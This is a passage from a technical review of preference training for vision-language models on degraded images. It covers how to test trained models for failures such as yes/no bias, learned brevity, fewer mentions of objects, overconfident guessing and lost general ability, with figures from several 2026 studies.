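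Adding a masked-image term is a fairly small change if a GRPO pipeline and a reliable answer key are already in place. A cautious start would be a weight of 0.01 with both entropy terms switched on, as Wang and colleagues recommend for training without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For short factual questions about tables or photographs, DPO is the more sensible first attempt, with label-based pairs if the answers are known and label-free pairs otherwise.

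## Testing the trained model and recognising failures

A trained model can score higher on clean images without reading them any better. It may write shorter answers, mention fewer objects, answer "Yes" more often or guess where it used to hedge. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these changes from better image reading. A useful test also compares at least three models: the model before preference training, the model after it, and a control trained on pairs with hardly any quality gap.

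All three models should answer the same questions, none of which influenced the choice of degradation or checkpoint. A thousand questions give a rough picture, because if one model is right and the other wrong on 15 per cent of them, chance can move the gap in accuracy by about 2.4 points either way. For every question, the models should see the clean image, a mildly degraded copy and a copy so damaged that a person couldn't answer from it. Most of the checks below need only the complete answers and their token probabilities, so both are worth saving.

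| Possible failure | Sign | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to one degradation only | The gain disappears with another kind of damage | Use several kinds of degradation for the rejected answers |
| Bias towards "Yes" or "No" | Accuracy rises for one true answer and falls for the other | Balance "Yes" and "No" among the rejected answers |
| Learned brevity | A control trained only to prefer shorter answers gains as much | Match the two answers for length |
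| Saying less | Hallucinations and correctly named objects fall together | Reduce the weight of the image contrast |
| Guessing | Wrong answers about unreadable images stay confident | Add pairs that reward declining |
| Loss of general ability | Scores fall on tasks unlike the training data | Train for fewer steps or raise $\beta$ |
| Right answers from misread images | Descriptions of the image contain as many errors as before | Build pairs that differ in what they say about the image |

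### Accuracy on degraded images

Huang and colleagues also tested their trained models on images shrunk to a tenth of their width and height. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model after training on HiTab:

| Training | WikiTQ, full size (%) | WikiTQ, shrunk (%) | HiTab, full size (%) | HiTab, shrunk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.40 | 40.00 | 67.93 | 33.46 |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 65.90 | 45.35 | 69.89 | 34.34 |
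| Label-free pairs | 67.15 | 47.95 | 71.91 | 36.43 |
| Label-based pairs | 69.90 | 50.95 | 71.40 | 37.44 |

On WikiTQ, training on label-based pairs added 10.95 points for shrunken tables and 3.50 for full-size ones, so the model became more robust to shrinking as well as more accurate. On HiTab the two gains were nearly equal, at 3.98 and 3.47 points, so the model became more accurate, but shrinking the tables still lowered its accuracy by about as much as before.

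Fine-tuning on correct answers also added 5.35 points on shrunken WikiTQ tables, even though it slightly lowered the full-size score. About half of the gain from label-based pairs therefore doesn't require degraded images. This may be because almost any training makes the model give an answer in the expected format instead of reasoning at length about a table it can hardly read. Counting the replies without a usable answer before and after training would test this.

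Huang and colleagues write that their method consistently beats both fine-tuning and the untrained model on shrunken images. It usually does, but label-free training on HiTab lowered the model's score on shrunken MathVision images from 23.95 to 22.37 per cent. Fine-tuning was less reliable. Fine-tuning on VQA v2 photographs, for example, lowered the model's score on shrunken HiTab tables to 29.42 per cent.

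These tests used the same degradation that had produced the rejected answers, so they don't show whether the robustness extends to noise or blur. A broader test should include a different kind of damage and increase its strength until accuracy collapses. Standard severity levels may be too mild to reach that point. Fauzan and Surya (2026, *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*) tested five open models of 2 to 5 billion parameters on photographs with simulated fog. At all five fog levels of ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions, accuracy stayed within 5 points of its value on clear images. They estimate that those levels correspond to a visibility of 55 to 110 metres, and that accuracy did not fall halfway to chance until visibility was down to 12 to 16 metres.

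A model that does better than another on clean images also starts with an advantage on degraded ones. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes this advantage by blurring only images on which both models had been right, then comparing how many answers each model gets wrong after the blurring.

### Yes-or-no questions under noise

Zhang and colleagues found that P²-DPO improved F1 by more than 4 points on POPE images at a noise level of 0.20. All the models they compared got worse under heavy noise.

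F1 is a poor measure for this test because it ignores correct "No" answers. On 100 questions, half with the answer "Yes", one model might say "Yes" correctly 30 times and wrongly twice, while another says it correctly 38 times and wrongly 10 times. Both answer 78 questions correctly, but their F1 scores are 73.2 and 77.6. The second model scores more than 4 points higher because it says "Yes" more often, although it is no more accurate.

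Noise and other image damage push many models towards answering "No". *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that LLaVA's F1 score on 300 yes-or-no questions fell from 0.94 to 0 when the image was removed, because the model answered "No" every time. Its accuracy was still 50 per cent. Fauzan and Surya saw the same pattern in the thickest fog, where three models recognised the object in the picture at most 1 per cent of the time but correctly rejected a wrong one at least 99 per cent of the time.

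Zhang and colleagues give only F1 for their noise test, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better perception. Reporting accuracy separately for questions whose true answer is "Yes" and those whose true answer is "No" would show this. Training can also overcorrect a bias towards "Yes". Models that Wadhawan and colleagues trained on their VaPR data lost much of their tendency to say "Yes" on NaturalBench, a test with deliberately difficult image pairs, but then said "No" more often than "Yes".

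### Answers that are shorter but no better

Because the model gives longer answers to shrunken images, training can reward brevity even if the model reads no better. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one 200, and training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The total log-probability falls by 1 for the chosen answer and by 2 for the rejected one. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin grows to 0.1 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644, although the model has learned nothing about the image.

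Wadhawan and colleagues avoid most of this by having GPT-4o edit a correct answer to introduce one targeted error. The two answers in a VaPR pair differ by 3 tokens on average, compared with average gaps of 15 to 27 tokens in four other preference datasets. The rejected answer is still longer in 79 per cent of VaPR pairs, but only by about one token.

Wadhawan and colleagues also describe a warning sign during training. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, meaning the model has moved in favour of the chosen answer. It quickly reached 100 per cent on POVID, a dataset with a gap of 16 tokens, but rose gradually on VaPR. They take the fast rise as evidence that the model was learning from length and style. It could also mean that the errors in POVID were easy to spot, so a fast rise doesn't prove a length bias, but it is a reason to inspect the pairs. On SIMA, a dataset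 of self-made pairs, reward accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent. A fifth of its pairs were duplicates, which suggests that many others differed too little to learn from.

The simplest way to match lengths is to discard pairs whose answers differ in length by more than, say, 10 per cent. With shrunken images, this could remove many useful pairs, because the length gap is especially large when the clean-image answer is right and the other is wrong. Editing the answers keeps those pairs. If the model misreads 48.3 as 43.8 in the shrunken table, one can replace 48.3 with 43.8 in the clean-image answer and use the result as the rejected answer. The two answers then differ only in an error the model really made.

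Wadhawan and colleagues suggest a similar combination, using a model's own confident answers as the chosen ones and a language model to edit them. The editor can be an open model, since training on pairs edited by Qwen3-32B gave 99 per cent of the performance obtained with GPT-4o.

One can test whether brevity explains an existing result by training a control model on pairs of clean-image answers that are both right or both wrong, with the shorter answer always marked as preferred. If the control improves as much as the model trained with degraded images, the gain probably has little to do with vision.

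### Fewer hallucinations because the model says less

A model that describes only the most obvious object in each picture will hardly ever hallucinate. AMBER therefore also measures coverage, the share of the objects in a picture that the description mentions. *PEA-DPO* reports both measures for several versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from 2025:

| Model | Coverage (%) | Descriptions with a hallucination (%) |
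|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| mDPO | 52.4 | 24.5 |
| RLAIF-V | 50.4 | 16.2 |
| OPA-DPO | 47.9 | 11.6 |
| PEA-DPO | 46.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0 | 75.1 |

Gemini names far more objects than the other models, so it has more chances to make a mistake, which helps explain its very poor score in the last column. On AMBER's other measure, the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the picture, it scores 9.5 per cent, not much worse than the untrained LLaVA's 7.8. Among the trained models, the two with the fewest hallucinations also have the lowest coverage. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since mDPO's coverage rose slightly.

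The PEA-DPO researchers acknowledge that their model is slightly conservative and avoids uncertain statements. To address the suspicion that it merely says less, they report its recall on Object HalBench. It was 52.30 per cent, compared with 54.50 for DAMA, another DPO variant, and 43.29 for OPA-DPO, while the model's hallucination rate was much lower than either rival's. This is reasonable evidence that PEA-DPO doesn't beat its rivals only by saying less. It doesn't show how much the training changed the model, because the comparison leaves out the untrained LLaVA.

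A rough calculation suggests that shorter descriptions explain only part of the improvement. Coverage fell from 51.0 to 46.7, so the model names about 8 per cent fewer of the objects present. If it had dropped 8 per cent of all its mentions at random, its hallucination rate would have fallen from 36.4 to about 34 per cent, but it actually fell to 10.3. The true effect of leaving objects out could be much larger than this calculation suggests, because a cautious model omits the mentions it is least confident in, and those are more often wrong.

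The 13-billion-parameter model seems to do better, with a coverage of 50.0 per cent. However, the AMBER figures for the untrained 13-billion-parameter LLaVA are identical to those for the 7-billion-parameter one in all four columns. This is probably a copying error, so the effect of training on the larger model's scores is unknown.

A fairer test compares models at equal coverage, for example by asking the trained model for more detail until it names as many real objects as it did before training. If the hallucinations return, the training has mostly taught the model to stop earlier. Someone who needs complete descriptions could lower the weight of the image-contrast loss or add pairs whose chosen answer mentions more of what is in the picture.

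### Guessing when the image is unreadable

A model shown an illegible table should say that it is illegible. Training with degraded images could discourage this in two ways. First, P²-DPO's noise pairs can reward a guess when the noise has destroyed the evidence. Second, in response-contrast pairs, if the model says the figures in a shrunken table are too small to read, that honest reply becomes the rejected answer. Label-based filtering keeps the pair because the reply doesn't match the answer key.

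Training scores an honest refusal under the clean image, where it would be wrong, so the model could in principle learn to decline only when it should. No study of this kind of training seems to have measured abstention or calibration, so whether the model does learn this is an open question. Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on degraded images, but their tests can't reveal whether a model guesses when it should decline, because guessing scores higher on average than declining.

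Research shows that models are already overconfident without this training. Fauzan and Surya asked Qwen3-VL-2B which of four objects was inside a red box on photographs with varying amounts of fog. It was right 99 per cent of the time without fog and 25 per cent in the thickest fog, no better than chance. In the thickest fog, it still gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.81 and stated a confidence of 0.90. Telling the model to state a low confidence if the image was unclear didn't help.

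Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B on damaged photographs of food. The model's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, including severe low light, where its accuracy fell from 99 to 22 per cent.

These results also show why expected calibration error, a common summary, can mislead. It averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 and is right 99 per cent of the time has an error of only 0.09, although its confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers. Ferdous prefers AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

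On clean photographs, Ferdous reports an AUROC of 0.92 for token probabilities and 0.49 for stated confidence, but the model got only one of the 100 questions wrong, so both figures depend on that one answer. The larger fog experiment gives firmer evidence that token probabilities are useful until the image is nearly unreadable. For Qwen3-VL-2B, their AUROC was 0.98 in light fog, 0.89 at a visibility of 15.6 metres and 0.53 in the thickest fog. Ferdous therefore recommends a separate check of image quality before the model answers.

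### Testing whether the model declines

Confidence scores show whether a system could filter out bad answers. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) calls this selective prediction, where the system answers only when confidence is high enough. A separate test is whether the model declines by itself, and the result can depend heavily on how the option to decline is worded. When Fauzan and Surya offered "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", Qwen3-VL-2B chose it for 85 per cent of the questions at a visibility of 7.8 metres. When the option was "I don't know", it declined only 53 per cent. On yes-or-no questions it almost never declined under either wording and answered "No" instead, so POPE, which consists of yes-or-no questions, is a poor test of abstention.

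Without such an option, models rarely decline. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested eleven models on 300 questions about ordinary photographs. For half of the questions, the picture didn't contain enough evidence to answer. The eight open models declined only 11.4 per cent of these unanswerable questions on average, and the three closed models declined 16.3 per cent. When He and Chen asked directly whether each question was answerable, the open models identified 78.0 per cent of the unanswerable ones and the closed models identified 94.9 per cent. But the open models then also rejected 22.8 per cent of the answerable questions, and the closed models rejected 31.6 per cent.

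A test must count refusals on readable images as well as on unreadable ones. SmolVLM2-2.2B, an extreme case, chose the "too unclear" option for 96 per cent of clean photographs. The scoring rules also need to treat a hedged answer as an answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026) counts "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer because the model still commits itself.

Open questions are better than multiple choice for testing whether a model uses the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) removed the images from 4,751 questions, and for 46 per cent of them at least one of five commercial and open models still answered correctly. The share was 61 per cent for multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are common, and 17.5 per cent for open questions of other kinds.

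Testing a model on degraded images is more reliable than asking it how well it copes with them. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models to predict how far their accuracy would fall as images got worse. Many predicted too large a drop, often to zero, so models can be pessimistic about degraded images in general while being overconfident about a particular image. The average drop in other models' accuracy nearly always predicted a model's drop better than its own estimate did.

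Training can improve abstention considerably. He and Chen's method, Rep2Act, makes the model write a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before it explains itself and replies. It builds on their finding that the model's internal activations already separate the two cases fairly well. Rep2Act raised the share of correct decisions to answer or decline from 59.33 to 88.67 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, training reduced Aya-Vision-8B's share of unsupported answers to questions with a missing image from 65.2 to 11.6 per cent. The trained model wrongly declined only 3.5 per cent of questions that came with a real image.

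This idea is easy to adapt using degraded images. For a table shrunk until it is illegible, the chosen answer would say that the figures are too small to read, and the rejected answer would be the model's guess. Training would score both answers given the illegible copy. The training set would also need pairs with legible copies and correct answers, or the model could reduce the loss by declining to answer every question. An easier first step is to search the existing rejected answers for honest refusals and remove those pairs.

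### Loss of general ability

PEA-DPO's 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 points on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, and 2.8 on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. On MMMU, which uses university-level exam questions with images, it lost 1.3 points on the validation set and 1.9 on the test set, where it fell from 35.3 to 33.4 per cent. The researchers call this comparable performance. But random guessing would score roughly 25 per cent, so the model lost nearly a fifth of its lead over guessing on the test set.

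The training settings may be part of the cause. PEA-DPO has no reference model to keep the new model near its starting point, and it updates all the weights for 5,000 steps of 32 pairs each, or about seven passes through the data. Wadhawan and colleagues used ordinary DPO and trained only a small set of added weights. Across their six models, MMMU scores changed by between −0.8 and +0.5 points. They attribute the lack of improvement to preference training itself, which earlier work found improves truthfulness more than factual knowledge.

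Fine-tuning on the same VaPR answers did more harm than DPO. It lowered the MMMU score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, whereas DPO lowered it to 50.6. Switching from DPO to fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to restore lost ability. It makes more sense to save checkpoints throughout training and test each on a task unlike the training data. If scores on that task fall while hallucination has stopped decreasing, an earlier checkpoint is the better model.

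### Checking what the model says it sees

The image-removal test shows whether a model needs its images. Jiang and colleagues use their own results to warn against treating a larger drop in accuracy as evidence of better perception. Their reinforcement learning method, SRPO, gives separate credit for describing the image and for reasoning about it. On three benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with SRPO had the highest accuracy with the original images and the lowest with masked or mismatched ones. That could mean that the model relied more on image content, or that corrupted images disrupted its answers more easily.

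Huang and colleagues treat a smaller drop on damaged images as a success, which seems to contradict the idea that a large drop is good. The interpretation depends on whether the evidence is still visible, as it does in Gao and colleagues' training method, so someone has to check how legible the test images are before interpreting a drop of any size.

In addition to the masking test, Jiang and colleagues audited what the models said about each picture. They took 100 questions from each of LogicVista, MathVerse and MathVista and had every model describe the relevant visual evidence before reasoning. Two language models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna, then judged the visual statements separately. The audit measured the share of key facts each model extracted correctly and the share of its answers with at least one confirmed visual error. Using both measures prevents a model from scoring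 well by saying little.

Compared with DAPO, SRPO raised the share of key facts by 1.8 to 4.9 points and lowered the share of answers with an error by 3 to 14 points. With 100 questions per benchmark, 3 points is only three answers, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Both judges favoured SRPO on all three benchmarks, which makes an overall improvement likely. Jiang and colleagues add that the audit doesn't prove that better perception caused the higher accuracy.

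An audit also finds mistakes that accuracy scores don't show. In one example, a model trained with GRPO mistook side lengths for angles but still reached the right answer, so an ordinary test would have counted it as a success.

The audit can be simpler and more exact for tables, because HiTab and WikiTQ tables exist as structured data. The model can list the cells it used, and a program can compare each one with the original without a judge. If accuracy has risen after training but the model misreads as many cells as before, the improvement came from something other than reading the image more accurately.
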